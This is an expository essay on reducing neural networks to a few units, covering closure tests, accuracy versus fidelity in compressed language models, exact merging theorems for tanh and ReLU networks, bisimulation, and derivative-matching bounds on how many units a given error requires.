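# Reducing large neural networks to a few units while preserving their behaviour

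## What it means to reduce a neural network and what could be preserved

An artificial neural network is a program that passes numbers through many simple elements called units, which loosely imitate nerve cells. Such networks recognise images, translate between languages and, in the form of large language models, write text. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until its outputs are good enough, so no programmer writes down the rule it follows. The resulting numbers are a complete description of the computation, but one far too long for anyone to follow.

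Reducing a network means replacing its description with one that has fewer parts. Physicists call this coarse-graining, as when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and leave out the position of each molecule. When this works for a neural network is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what the smaller description is meant to preserve.

### A network of five units

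Every unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of the connection that carries it, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. The result is the unit's activation, which it sends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* calls the units that receive the information to be processed input units, those that hold the result output units, and those in between hidden units. Units usually form layers. Since all units apply much the same function, what a network can do depends mostly on its weights.

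A network from the psychologist Christopher Green's *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science* (2001) is small enough to work by hand. It has two input units, A and B, two hidden units, C and D, and one output unit, E:

C = 0.5A + 0.3B

D = 0.4A + 0.2B

E = 1 if 1.5C + 0.8D is greater than 1, and otherwise 0

The threshold of 1 is equivalent to a bias of −1. If A is 1 and B is 0, then C is 0.5 and D is 0.4. E receives 0.75 + 0.32 = 1.07, so it switches on.

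### The three parts of a reduction

A reduction needs a map from the network's full list of activations (the fine state) to a shorter list (the coarse state). It also needs a rule that computes the coarse state from the input or, in a network that keeps running, computes the next coarse state from the current one. Finally, it needs a readout that predicts the output from the coarse state.

In the five-unit network, the coarse state can be the single number s = 1.5C + 0.8D. Substituting the formulas for C and D gives the rule s = 1.07A + 0.61B. The readout is that E switches on when s is greater than 1. This number replaces the two hidden units, and the prediction is right for every input.

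The basic test of a reduction compares two routes. Someone can run the original network and then apply the map, or apply the map first and then run the coarse rule. Both should arrive at the same coarse state. Write F for one step of the original network, π for the map, f for the coarse rule and x for a fine state. The test is then

π(F(x)) = f(π(x))

for every state x that matters. The readout has to give the original network's output as well. When the equation holds, the retained quantities determine their own future without the discarded detail, a property known as closure. It may hold only approximately, and then the size of the gap is what one wants to know.

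The test can fail if the coarse state is chosen less carefully. Suppose we keep only the average of the two hidden units, m = (C + D)/2. The rule is then m = 0.45A + 0.25B, and a sensible readout switches E on when m is greater than 0.4. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, this reduced model is right in all four cases. But if A is 6 and B is −9, the hidden units are 0.3 and 0.6, the total reaching E is 0.93, and E stays off. The average is 0.45, the same as for the input (1, 0), where E came on. No readout from m can be right in both cases, because the average discards information that the output depends on.

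Large networks can also pass the test. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes a simulated linear network of 5,000 units whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions. Suppose there is no noise and each step multiplies the list of activations x by a weight matrix W. If W has rank six, it factors as W = UVᵀ, where U and V each have 5,000 rows and six columns. If we use z = Vᵀx as the coarse state, the next coarse state is VᵀUz, which depends only on z, and Uz gives all 5,000 activations at the next step. The coarse rule has 36 weights, compared with 25 million in the original network. The map V from activations to the coarse state holds another 30,000 numbers, so anyone counting the parts of a reduced model should say whether the count includes them.

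### What a reduction may preserve

"The same behaviour" can mean at least five things, here in rough order from weak to strong.

1. Accuracy on a task. The reduced model gets as many answers right as the original network, though perhaps different ones.
2. Outputs on a dataset. The two give the same outputs on a particular collection of inputs, mistakes included. The average m manages this on the four inputs made of zeros and ones.
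3. Outputs on every allowed input. The natural measure here is the worst-case error, the largest difference between the two outputs over the whole allowed range. The weighted sum s passes and m does not, as the input (6, −9) showed.
4. Behaviour over time. In a network that feeds its activations back into itself, the coarse state has to follow the whole course of the activity. An error too small to notice in one step can grow over a thousand.
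5. Response to interventions. Someone sets an internal quantity to a chosen value, and the reduced model has to predict what follows.

The five-unit network shows why the last demand is separate. If the input is (1, 0) and we force C to 0 and D to 0.9, the average is still 0.45, so the model built on m predicts that E stays on. But the total reaching E drops to 0.72, and E goes off. The model built on m is right on all four ordinary inputs but wrong about this intervention. The weighted sum gives the right answer because it also drops to 0.72.

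The order is not strictly logical. A reduced model might predict interventions well on familiar inputs but go wrong on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from those used to train the network or build the reduction.

### Why accuracy is not fidelity

Accuracy measures how well a model's answers match the correct ones, while fidelity measures how well the reduced model's outputs match those of the original network, including its mistakes.

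Two models with the same accuracy can still disagree on many questions. If each answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, they could agree on as few as 80, when they fail on different questions, or on all 100, when they give the same wrong answers to the same ten. With yes-or-no questions and statistically independent mistakes, they would agree on about 82, because both would be right on about 81 and both wrong on about one. High agreement does limit the difference in accuracy, since two models that agree on 99% of questions cannot differ in accuracy by more than one percentage point.

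Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared language models with compressed versions of themselves. They found that some answers changed from right to wrong and a similar proportion changed from wrong to right. They call these changes flips. Accuracy hardly changes because the two kinds of flip cancel out. In open-ended writing, where there is no such cancelling, the compressed models did significantly worse than the originals.

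*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports 1,707 evaluations of compressed models, of which 145 had exactly the same accuracy as the uncompressed baseline. In half of those 145, more than 7% of the answers had changed between right and wrong. The most extreme case was a 198-question test on which 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right, about a third of the total. An exact tie can easily occur by chance on so short a test, and this case comes from the noisier part of the data. Still, these counts probably understate the disagreement, because they omit switches from one wrong answer to another.

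A compressed model loses fidelity even when it corrects the original's mistakes. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) divides flips into "leapfrogs", where the compressed model is right and the original wrong, and "drops", where the reverse holds. The change in score depends on the difference between the two counts, while the loss of fidelity depends on their sum. A method can therefore bring outputs closer to the original's while lowering the score. In one setting in *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement* (2026), the compressed model's output probabilities moved closer to the original's, but its average task accuracy fell. The score may matter more to someone who wants a useful product. Someone who wants to learn about the original network from the reduced model needs fidelity, because the original's mistakes also need explaining.

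### Fewer units and fewer bits

Much of this evidence comes from quantization, which stores each weight with less precision but doesn't reduce the number of weights. A model with seven billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at four.

The same is true of the five-unit network. Rounding every weight to the nearest quarter leaves its outputs on the four zero-or-one inputs unchanged, but anyone following the computation still has to deal with five units and six weights, whereas using the number s removes a unit from the explanation. Quantization reduces the memory and computation a network needs. Studies of it are good evidence that accuracy can hide changes in behaviour, but not that a network has a description with few parts.

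### The question in connectionist psychology

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1980s, when the connectionist movement began to model reading, memory and language with networks of at most a few thousand units. Connectionists had to explain how such a network relates to the ordinary vocabulary of concepts and rules.

Smolensky (1988) gave the most developed answer in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. He argued that a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns. (Superposition, the storing of more features than there are units, is a later and more exact form of this idea.) A complete, formal and precise description is therefore generally tractable only at the level of the units. Descriptions in terms of concepts and rules approximate it, as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics, and part of the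 theorist's job is to work out where and why the approximation holds.

His best example is a small network that answers questions about an electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance goes up. Given a well-posed problem and unlimited time, the network always settles on the correct answer, as if someone had programmed Ohm's law into it. With too little time or contradictory information, it gives a compromise that may break the law. "It obeys Ohm's law" is therefore an accurate reduced description of the network only when the problem is well posed and time is unlimited.

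Smolensky also noted that the higher level is exact in a purely linear network, where the patterns obey the same kind of laws as the units. That is why the weighted sum s worked perfectly above, where C and D only add and multiply. Most interesting networks pass their sums through a nonlinear activation function, and for those he claimed only an approximate resemblance between the levels.

He was also wary of using averages as physicists do. A physicist might be asked for the paths of 20 particles in a gas of 10,000, all with different masses and different forces between them. The physicist would probably assume equal masses and random interactions, compute an average collision time, and leave any further detail to a computer. Questions about a trained network are often like the original question about individual paths, because the network's particular weights hold what it has learned.

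In *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, Green raised a more basic objection. In a traditional model of grammar, each rule has a specific function, so removing the one that attaches nouns to noun phrases makes the output fail in a predictable way. Green asked what would justify "unit 123" of a network and suspected that the network would do just as well without it. If a model with 326 units fits the data, one with 325 or 300 might too, and nobody would conclude that the mind uses 326 of anything. He imagined a historian whose network, with 72 hidden units, correctly reproduces the outcomes of past uprisings. Unless the historian can explain what those units do, he has learned very little about revolutions. Green concluded that such networks could count as theories only if their units stood for real neurons, a claim most connectionists were unwilling to make.

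His argument assumes that any theory in the network must have the units as its terms. Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, denied this and pointed to work by David Plaut and Tim Shallice on a network that imitates deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people confuse words that look alike and words that are related in meaning. Plaut and Shallice varied the architecture, the training procedure and the definition of the task, and the pattern of errors hardly changed. In all versions, word meanings formed stable attractors, states towards which nearby states settle. On this view, the interchangeability of Green's units helps with reduction, because whatever the networks with 300 and 326 units share is a candidate for the reduced description. But describing the meanings as attractors explains a general pattern of errors without predicting the network's answer to a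 given word, so it falls short of even the second item on the list.

The same disagreement continues over much larger networks. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), many researchers who study the insides of trained networks work on the assumption that these networks implement algorithms which people can, to some degree, understand. The paper also describes this research as still largely qualitative. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording had argued in 2019 that networks trained to recognise objects are far easier to understand through the code that produces them than through the connections that result. They observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define such a network, but specifying what it knows after training takes millions of weights.

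The code is short, but it is not a reduced model in the sense used here. Predicting an output from it requires running the training, which produces all the weights again. The description must also include the training data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) raises the question of whether an account of vision must therefore include all of ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. The review also suggests that a more compact account may be possible, because only certain sets of weights perform well and these may share essential properties. The linear network has 25 million weights but only six coarse variables, so a large number of weights does not by itself rule out a short description. Whether trained nonlinear networks have similarly short descriptions, and whether people could understand them, are empirical questions.

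Different kinds of evidence support different claims about a reduction. A theorem can prove that a reduction is exact for every allowed input, or that no reduction below a certain size is possible, provided the network meets its assumptions. Theories of averages give conditions under which a few quantities predict the behaviour of a very large population of units, but they usually don't establish how well this works for a network of ordinary size. Researchers can test whether a method finds the correct reduction by building a network whose reduction they already know, though such networks tend to be simpler than the ones people use. Experiments on trained networks measure how much performance is lost when units are removed or merged, or when a smaller network is trained to imitate the whole (distillation), but the results apply only to the networks and data tested. Interventions can show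 that a reduced model produces the right outputs through the wrong internal process. Tests on unfamiliar inputs can refute a claim that a reduction holds for every input, but no finite number of them can prove it.

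## Theorems on merging units without any loss

Far fewer reductions are exact when units use a nonlinear activation function than when they are linear, like the hidden units of the five-unit network. For some kinds of nonlinear network, mathematicians have proved which reductions have a worst-case error of zero. (Some of the compression literature calls a method lossless when accuracy merely stays the same, which is a much weaker claim.)

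### Redundant units in a single hidden layer

The clearest results concern networks with one hidden layer whose units use the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, as their activation function. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between −1 and 1. It is also odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). With one input x and h hidden units, the network computes

f(x) = d + a₁·tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕ·tanh(bₕx + cₕ)

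Here b is a unit's incoming weight, c its bias, a its outgoing weight, and d the bias of the output unit. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that a smaller network of this kind can compute the same function if and only if at least one of four conditions holds. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) lists the conditions and the step that removes a unit in each case.

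1. A unit's outgoing weight is zero. It contributes nothing, so we can delete it.
2. A unit's incoming weight is zero. It always sends the same value, so we can delete it and add a·tanh(c) to the output bias.
3. Two units have the same incoming weight and the same bias. Their activations are always equal, so one unit with the sum of their outgoing weights can replace both.
4. Two units have the same incoming weight and bias except that both signs are reversed. Their activations are always opposite, so one unit with the difference of their outgoing weights can replace both.

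With several inputs, the same conditions apply to the whole list of incoming weights. Condition 2 then requires all of a unit's incoming weights to be zero, and conditions 3 and 4 compare the two units' lists entry by entry.

Each condition clearly makes a unit redundant. Sussmann's theorem also establishes the converse, which is harder to prove. If none of the conditions holds, no tanh network with fewer hidden units can compute the same function.

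Farrugia-Roberts turns the conditions into an algorithm that finds the smallest equivalent network. It first deletes every unit with zero incoming weight and corrects the output bias. It then reverses signs where necessary so that mirror-image units match, sorts the remaining units by incoming weight and bias, and merges those that match. Finally, it deletes any merged unit whose outgoing weight is zero. This step must follow merging because matching units with nonzero outgoing weights, such as 2 and −2, can cancel each other. The running time grows slightly faster than the number of units.

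The number of hidden units left at the end is the rank of the network. For a linear network this is the ordinary rank of a matrix, which was six in the simulated network of 5,000 units described earlier. A linear map's rank can't exceed its number of inputs or outputs, so a linear network with one input and one output never needs more than one hidden unit. Tanh networks have no such limit, and one with a single input, a single output and 10,000 hidden units may need all 10,000.

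Here is an example with three hidden units, the last of which receives no input:

f(x) = 3·tanh(2x + 1) + 1·tanh(−2x − 1) + 2·tanh(0.5)

The third unit always contributes about 0.92, which can go into the output bias. The second unit is the mirror image of the first, so its outgoing weight is subtracted from the first unit's. The result is

f(x) = 2·tanh(2x + 1) + 0.92

and the rank is one. If the first outgoing weight were 1 instead of 3, the first two units would cancel completely and the rank would be zero.

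If the second unit's −2x is changed to −1.9x, the first two units no longer meet any of the conditions, so the rank is two and an exact merge is impossible. Using 2·tanh(2x + 1) anyway gives an error of tanh(2x + 1) − tanh(1.9x + 1). The error is largest near x = −0.7, where it is about 0.06 in magnitude. The output spans a range of about 4, so the largest error is roughly 1.5% of that range.

Using 2·tanh(2.05x + 1) as the merged unit further reduces the worst-case error, to about 0.005. The best weight is larger than both 1.9 and 2 because the network subtracts the second unit's contribution, which makes the combined curve slightly steeper than either unit's own.

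### Why trained networks rarely qualify

The reducible networks form a set of measure zero, so a network with weights drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being reducible. In a layer with a thousand inputs, condition 3 requires a thousand pairs of weights to match exactly, as well as the biases.

Farrugia-Roberts allows that training, which does not pick networks at random, might favour networks of this kind. Stephen Casper and colleagues (2021) found many units with weak or correlated outputs in trained networks and could remove them without much effect on performance. But this is evidence that units are nearly redundant, and Sussmann's theorem covers only exactly redundant units.

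A network that cannot be reduced without loss may still be close to one that can. Farrugia-Roberts defines the proximate rank as the lowest rank reachable by changing each weight and bias by at most ε. In the altered example with ε = 0.05, the proximate rank is one, because the incoming weights 2 and −1.9 can move to 1.95 and −1.95.

A quick algorithm gives an upper bound on this number. It goes through the units one at a time and puts each into the first group whose original unit is within ε, or otherwise starts a new group. In the altered example, the bound is two. The incoming weights differ by 0.1 once the signs agree, so the second unit is too far from the first to join its group, and the algorithm doesn't move both towards the middle.

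Farrugia-Roberts proved that deciding whether the proximate rank is at most r is NP-complete. Nobody has found an algorithm that always solves such a problem in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows, and none exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

The proof treats each hidden unit as a point in the plane, with its incoming weight and bias as coordinates. A group of units can merge if their points fit into a square with sides of length 2ε, so the problem is to decide whether r such squares can cover all the points. Farrugia-Roberts shows how to turn any logical formula into points that a certain number of squares can cover only if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes the formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard hard problem, and a fast method for finding the proximate rank would solve it. In one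 example, a formula becomes 68 points, which 34 squares cover.

This worst-case result relies on points arranged to make the problem difficult. Farrugia-Roberts compares the problem with k-means clustering, which is also NP-complete, though a simple algorithm often handles it well in practice. Trained networks may also be easy cases.

A more serious limitation is that closeness in weights is only a rough guide to closeness in behaviour. A reducible network with near enough weights is guaranteed to compute a similar function, but networks with very different weights can also compute similar functions. In the altered example, moving both incoming weights to 1.95 (with the signs aligned) gives the nearest reducible network, but its worst-case error is about 0.12. Moving both to 2.05 changes one of them three times as far, yet the error is only 0.005. A search for the smallest change in the weights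 would therefore pick the worse reduction.

### Grouping units in deep networks

Networks with several hidden layers need a way to carry a merge in one layer through to the next. Bisimulation, an existing idea from software and hardware verification, is suitable for this. It groups the states of a system so that states in the same group behave alike in a single step, and therefore in all later steps.

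Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, adapted this to neural networks. Two units in the same hidden layer may share a group if they have the same activation function, the same bias, and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. Each input and output unit stays in its own group.

Since only the totals have to match, units can share a group even if their individual weights differ. In Prabhakar's example, two units in the first hidden layer form a group, so they always have the same activation, p. Their connections to one unit in the second layer have weights 1 and 3, and their connections to another have weights 2 and 2. The first of these later units receives 1p + 3p = 4p from the pair, and the second receives 2p + 2p = 4p. The rest of their input also matches, so they form a group as well. In the reduced network, one unit replaces each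 pair, and a connection with weight 4 joins the two remaining units.

Prabhakar proved that the reduced network gives exactly the same output as the original for every input. The proof works through the layers in order. Grouped units in the first hidden layer have identical incoming weights, because no input units are grouped, so their activations are equal. If grouped units have equal activations in one layer, the matching totals ensure that grouped units in the next layer do too. The proof uses only the weights, biases and activation functions, so it requires no data.

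This is the two-route test from the previous section applied to one layer at a time, with a map π that keeps one activation for each group. The reduced network is guaranteed to pass the test only for states in which grouped units have equal activations. Ordinary inputs always produce such states, but an intervention may not. If someone sets one unit of the first pair to 1 and the other to 0, the two later units receive 1 and 2 from the pair, and the reduced network has only one number to represent both. A reduction can therefore be exact for every input and still fail to predict the effects of some interventions.

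Prabhakar also gave an algorithm for finding the smallest network this method allows. It first groups the units in each layer that share a bias and an activation function, then splits any group whose members receive different totals until no more splits are needed. The result isn't always the smallest network that computes the same function. The method amounts to applying condition 3 layer by layer, without using the other three conditions. In the tanh example, it would keep all three hidden units, although the rank is one.

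Ressi, Romanello and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks Reduction via Lumping*, pointed out that Prabhakar's condition was already familiar in another field. Researchers who study Markov chains, which are models of systems that jump at random between states, call it exact lumpability and use it to combine states. Ressi and colleagues then extended it to units that are proportional rather than equal. Their extension works for the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, an activation function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If r is positive, ReLU(rz) = r·ReLU(z). A unit whose incoming weights and bias are all twice those of another unit therefore always has twice its activation. For example,

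3·ReLU(2x + 1) + 1·ReLU(4x + 2) = 5·ReLU(2x + 1)

This reduction is also exact for all inputs and needs neither data nor retraining. It doesn't work for tanh, because tanh(2z) is not 2·tanh(z).

A longer version of this work, *Compressing neural networks via formal methods* (2024), also considers a unit whose incoming weights and bias are the sums of those of two other units. Such a unit is always redundant in a linear network, but with ReLU it is redundant only when the total inputs to the other two units never have opposite signs. If those inputs are 3 and −1, the third unit receives 2 and its activation is 2, but the other two have activations of 3 and 0, which add up to 3. More generally, any unit that is a combination of others can be removed from a linear network, but a ReLU unit of this kind may be active when the others are not. This is the main reason large reductions of linear networks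 don't carry over to nonlinear ones.

Proportional lumping doesn't find every exact reduction either. For every x,

ReLU(−x − 1) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1

so one of these four units is redundant, even though none of them is a positive multiple of another. Farrugia-Roberts wrote in 2023 that nobody had catalogued the additional redundancies of deeper networks, so Sussmann's complete list of conditions for one tanh layer had no general counterpart there.

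Restricting the inputs makes more reductions exact. If x is always between 0 and 1, a unit that computes ReLU(x − 5) always outputs 0, so deleting it changes nothing. In 2020, Thiago Serra and colleagues published an algorithm that uses a restricted input range to find some of the removable units in deep ReLU networks. The reduced network is guaranteed to match the original only for inputs in that range.

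### Allowing a small mismatch

Prabhakar acknowledged that many networks have no bisimulation that groups a large number of units, and so proposed an approximate version. In this version, units can share a group if their biases and their total incoming weights from each earlier group differ by at most δ.

This makes the reduced network less well defined. If two units have incoming weights 0.8 and 1.0, they may merge when δ = 0.2, and the merged unit can take either weight. A third unit may be close enough to the second but too far from the first. The second unit could then merge with either one, and there may be no single best grouping.

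Prabhakar derived a limit on how far the outputs can drift apart:

error ≤ b·((2a)ᵏ − 1)/(2a − 1)

Here k is the number of layers after the input, and a is the product of the number of units in the widest layer, the size of the largest weight, and the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for both tanh and ReLU). The number b is proportional to δ and grows with the number of groups and the size of the activations. The printed theorem has 2/a where this formula has 2a, but the steps of the proof give 2a.

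The error bound shrinks to zero as δ does, so the approximate theory includes the exact one. However, the bound is hardly informative for networks of realistic size. For a network with five layers after the input, at most 100 units in each, and no weight larger than 0.5, a is 50 and the factor multiplying b is about 100 million. The real error is probably far smaller, because the calculation assumes that the errors of all units reinforce one another in every layer. Prabhakar left experiments to future work.

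*Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network Compression* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) also uses the term "approximate bisimulation", but it compares only the outputs of two networks and doesn't group units. It defines the approximate bisimulation error as the worst-case error over a chosen set of inputs.

The error between the two networks can be computed by joining them into one. Both halves receive the same input and run side by side, and a final layer subtracts one output from the other. If one half has fewer layers, extra layers pass its values along unchanged. The error is then the largest output of the joined network. Existing methods, known as reachability analysis, can compute the set of outputs a network may produce from a given set of inputs. If a method overestimates this set, the result is still a valid upper limit on the error.

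The worst-case error can depend heavily on the input set. In the altered tanh example, using 2·tanh(2x + 1) gives a worst-case error of about 0.06 over all inputs, but less than 0.005 if x can't be negative.

Xiang and Shao applied their method to ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, where a smaller network makes safety checks faster. If every output of the smaller network is further from the unsafe values than the worst-case error, the original network must also be safe. The method can certify a reduced network produced by any means, but it doesn't show which units to merge. Chen, Mo and colleagues, in *Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation*, used distillation to lower the error of an already compressed network.

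More recently, Dhiman, Passarella and colleagues (2026) returned to grouping units in *Neural Network Compression by Approximate Differential Equivalence*. They rewrite a trained network as a system of polynomial differential equations, then apply a lumping method for such systems, which looks for units that change over time in approximately the same way. A single tolerance controls how closely the units must match and therefore how small the network becomes.

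Dhiman and colleagues tested this on synthetic data from nonlinear dynamical systems with known behaviour and on public regression benchmarks, in which a network predicts a number. They report that the method substantially reduced the number of weights while preserving accuracy. At similar levels of compression, it compared favourably with deleting the smallest weights and with Wanda, a pruning method that also uses the size of the activations. These results suggest that looking for similar units can work better than judging each weight separately. But the tolerance applies to the units' dynamics, and preserved accuracy doesn't establish fidelity to the original network.

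### What exact equivalence saves in a language model

A network can have many exact equivalents but no smaller ones. Sussmann showed that, for almost all tanh networks with one hidden layer, two networks of the same size compute the same function only if reordering hidden units and reversing signs can turn one into the other. A network with 100 hidden units has more than 10¹⁸⁸ such versions.

Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, used this kind of freedom to save storage space. A file compressor works best on data with repeated patterns, so some versions of a network compress to smaller files than others. The study's exact transformations reorder hidden units, rescale neighbouring layers by powers of two so that the changes cancel, and alter the internal coordinates of attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different words.

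Koike-Akino illustrates the principle with two matrices that a network applies one after the other. The first has rows (2, 4) and (4, 8), and the second has rows (1/2, 1/4) and (1, 1/2). Dividing the rows of the first by 2 and 4, and multiplying the columns of the second by the same numbers, leaves the product unchanged. This reduces the number of different values among the eight entries from six to two, 1 and 2, which makes them easier to compress. The first matrix also ends up with two identical rows, so the two units between the matrices could merge into one. However, Koike-Akino searched for smaller files and kept the number of units fixed.

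The main test used SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million weights. The general-purpose compressor Zstandard reduces it to about 208.5 million bytes. Exact transformations saved another 14,416 bytes, or about 0.007%. They saved 14,205 bytes on a version with 360 million weights. Koike-Akino checked samples of the outputs at the precision in which the weights are stored and found no difference.

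Allowing small changes in behaviour gave much larger savings. Rounding some weights and setting others to zero reduced the compressed size of the smaller model by 6.2%. On a test text, the modified model's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) matched the original's 97.3% of the time. A more permissive search saved up to 20.8% for the smaller model and 23.4% for the larger one. On one benchmark, the smaller model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 0.35% above the original's at a saving of 20.7% and 3.92% above it at 20.8%.

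As with quantization, these savings are measured in bytes and don't show how many units a language model could lose. They suggest that exact symmetries contribute very little to practical compression, at least for models like these, and that nearly all of the saving depends on accepting some error.

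## Theorems on how many units a given error requires

Exact merging removes few units from a trained network, so the more practical question is how many units are enough when some error is acceptable. *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and Ziyin, 2026) proves an upper bound on how many units each hidden layer has to keep in networks with smooth activation functions. The bound depends on the number of inputs, the size of the weights and the allowed error, but not directly on how many units the layer had. The error is the worst-case error over a bounded range of inputs.

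### Matching derivatives at one point

A hidden layer with n units affects the next layer only through weighted sums of the form

y(x) = v₁·σ(w₁·f(x)) + … + vₙ·σ(wₙ·f(x))

Here x is the network's input, f(x) is the list of activations in the previous layer, σ is the activation function, and wᵢ and vᵢ are a unit's incoming and outgoing weights.

If a function is smooth enough, its value and derivatives at one point determine it nearby, through its Taylor series. Wang and colleagues therefore describe each unit by its value at x = 0 and all its derivatives there up to some order k, taken with respect to the network's input. With d inputs, this gives

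D = (d + k)!/(d!·k!)

numbers per unit. If d and k are both 2, for example, D is 6, for the value, two first derivatives and three second derivatives.

If the layer has more than D units, their lists of D numbers are linearly dependent, and we can always find D or fewer units whose lists combine linearly to give all the others. The method keeps those units and deletes the rest. Before deleting a unit, it multiplies that unit's outgoing weight by the coefficients that express its list in terms of the kept units' lists, and adds the results to the kept units' outgoing weights. The sum y(x) then has the same value and the same derivatives up to order k at x = 0 as before.

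Here is an example with one input:

f(x) = tanh(0.2x) + tanh(0.4x) + tanh(0.6x)

None of Sussmann's conditions holds, so no smaller tanh network computes this function exactly. But the Taylor series of tanh(bx) begins bx − (bx)³/3 and has no even terms. To match every derivative up to the fourth, we only have to preserve two sums, of outgoing weight times b and of outgoing weight times b³. Two units can do that, even though D is 5:

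1.8·tanh(0.4x) + 0.8·tanh(0.6x)

The difference between the two functions is at most 0.0008 for x between −1 and 1, and at most 0.00003 between −0.5 and 0.5. At x = 3 it is 0.06. For very large x the original approaches 3 and the reduced network approaches 2.6, so the two match closely only over a limited range of inputs.

The reduced network also mispredicts the effects of interventions on single units. Setting the middle unit to zero subtracts tanh(0.4x) from the original's output but 1.8·tanh(0.4x) from the reduced network's, because that unit now also supplies part of the removed unit's contribution.

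### From matched derivatives to an error bound

Since the two sums agree up to order k, they can differ only in the remainder of the Taylor series. Wang and colleagues show that

error ≤ (1 + D)·K·(R/ρ)ᵏ⁺¹

R is the largest distance of any allowed input from zero, and ρ is a distance within which every unit's Taylor series converges. The bound requires R to be less than ρ. The tanh series converges only while a unit's total input is below π/2 in magnitude, so in the example, where the largest weight is 0.6, the theorem applies only for x between about −2.6 and 2.6. The constant K depends mainly on the size of the outgoing weights and the activations.

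Raising k increases D fairly slowly and shrinks the last factor geometrically. With two inputs, K = 1 and ρ = 2R, an error of 0.01 requires k = 13 and at most 105 units. An error of 0.0001 requires k = 21 and at most 253 units. In general, the upper limit on the number of units grows like (log(1/error))^d.

For a network with several hidden layers, the proof starts at the last one and works backwards. Reducing a layer can make its outgoing weights up to D times larger in total, and these are the next layer's incoming weights. Larger incoming weights can make ρ smaller for that next layer, which would spoil the bound if it had not already been reduced. Each layer gets an equal share of the allowed error, adjusted for how much the later layers might amplify it.

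These results show how many units are enough, but a given network may need far fewer. Wang and colleagues give no matching lower limit. They cite a 1999 result by Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus, who constructed an unusual smooth activation function that lets networks of one fixed size approximate any continuous function. So no lower limit based on the number of units alone can hold for every smooth activation function.

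### Tests on random and trained networks

Wang and colleagues tried the method on a network with two inputs, two outputs and four hidden layers of 1,024 units each. With k = 10, every hidden layer shrank to 66 units, which cut the number of weights from about 3.1 million to about 13,000.

With the sigmoid activation function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, the error fell to the level of rounding error at about k = 2, or six units per layer, for inputs within a distance of 1 from the origin. With GELU, a smooth function common in language models, the error at k = 10 was below 10⁻⁷ over the same range and about 10⁻⁵ for inputs up to a distance of 2. Starting from the first layer instead of the last made no visible difference.

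However, this network was untrained, with random weights. Such networks probably compute very simple functions, and another experiment in the same work supports this. Wang and colleagues trained five sigmoid networks, each with three hidden layers of 512 units, to reproduce a smooth function of two inputs. They then reduced every hidden layer to 66 units. The largest discrepancy they could find between an original network and its reduced version was typically 0.0023. When they reduced the untrained versions of the same networks in the same way, it was typically 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹, about 90 million times smaller.

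The trained networks could still be reduced to a median of 28 units per layer, with 304 times fewer parameters, while keeping the mean squared error on the task within 5% of the original's. The number of units needed ranged from 21 to 66 across the five networks. The reduced networks' outputs also stayed close to those of the originals, with a discrepancy of 0.0023, well below the original networks' typical error of about 0.016.

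The theorem guarantees none of this, because R was more than three times ρ in the second hidden layer of all five networks. The method evidently works in some cases that the proof doesn't cover. It is unclear how far this extends beyond smooth functions of two inputs.

### Why the number of inputs matters so much

The limit D rises steeply with the number of inputs:

| Inputs (d) | Order (k) | Most units kept (D) |
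|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 66 |
| 10 | 10 | 184,756 |
| 784 | 1 | 785 |
| 784 | 2 | 308,505 |

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. Even if we match only first and second derivatives, the theorem's reduced network may have 308,505 units per layer. A layer with a few thousand units is below that, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any can be removed. The problem is worse for text, because a language model turns each token into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers and processes many tokens at once, so d can be in the millions.

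The table also doesn't give the error at a given k. If K is 1 and ρ is twice R, an error of 0.01 with ten inputs requires k = 39, which makes D about 8.2 billion. If ρ is ten times R, then k = 5 and 3,003 units are enough. The guarantee is therefore useful for ten inputs only if they stay well inside the region where the Taylor series converges.

Wang and colleagues respond by appealing to an effective input dimension. If every image in a collection shows the same smooth pattern, shifted left or right, then the shift determines all 784 pixels, and the network's output is a function of that one number. The theorem then holds with d = 1, provided the network is still smooth enough as a function of the shift. A narrow early layer can also help, because if one layer has five units, everything after it depends on only five numbers.

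Common image collections have an estimated intrinsic dimension between about 10 and 50. With k = 5, that range gives limits between 3,003 and about 3.5 million units, and the lower end is comparable to the size of real layers. But the theorem requires the images to lie exactly on a low-dimensional surface, and these estimates describe images that lie near one. Wang and colleagues leave the approximate case open. This seems to me the most important gap in the argument, because without that case the theorem is of little use for images or text.

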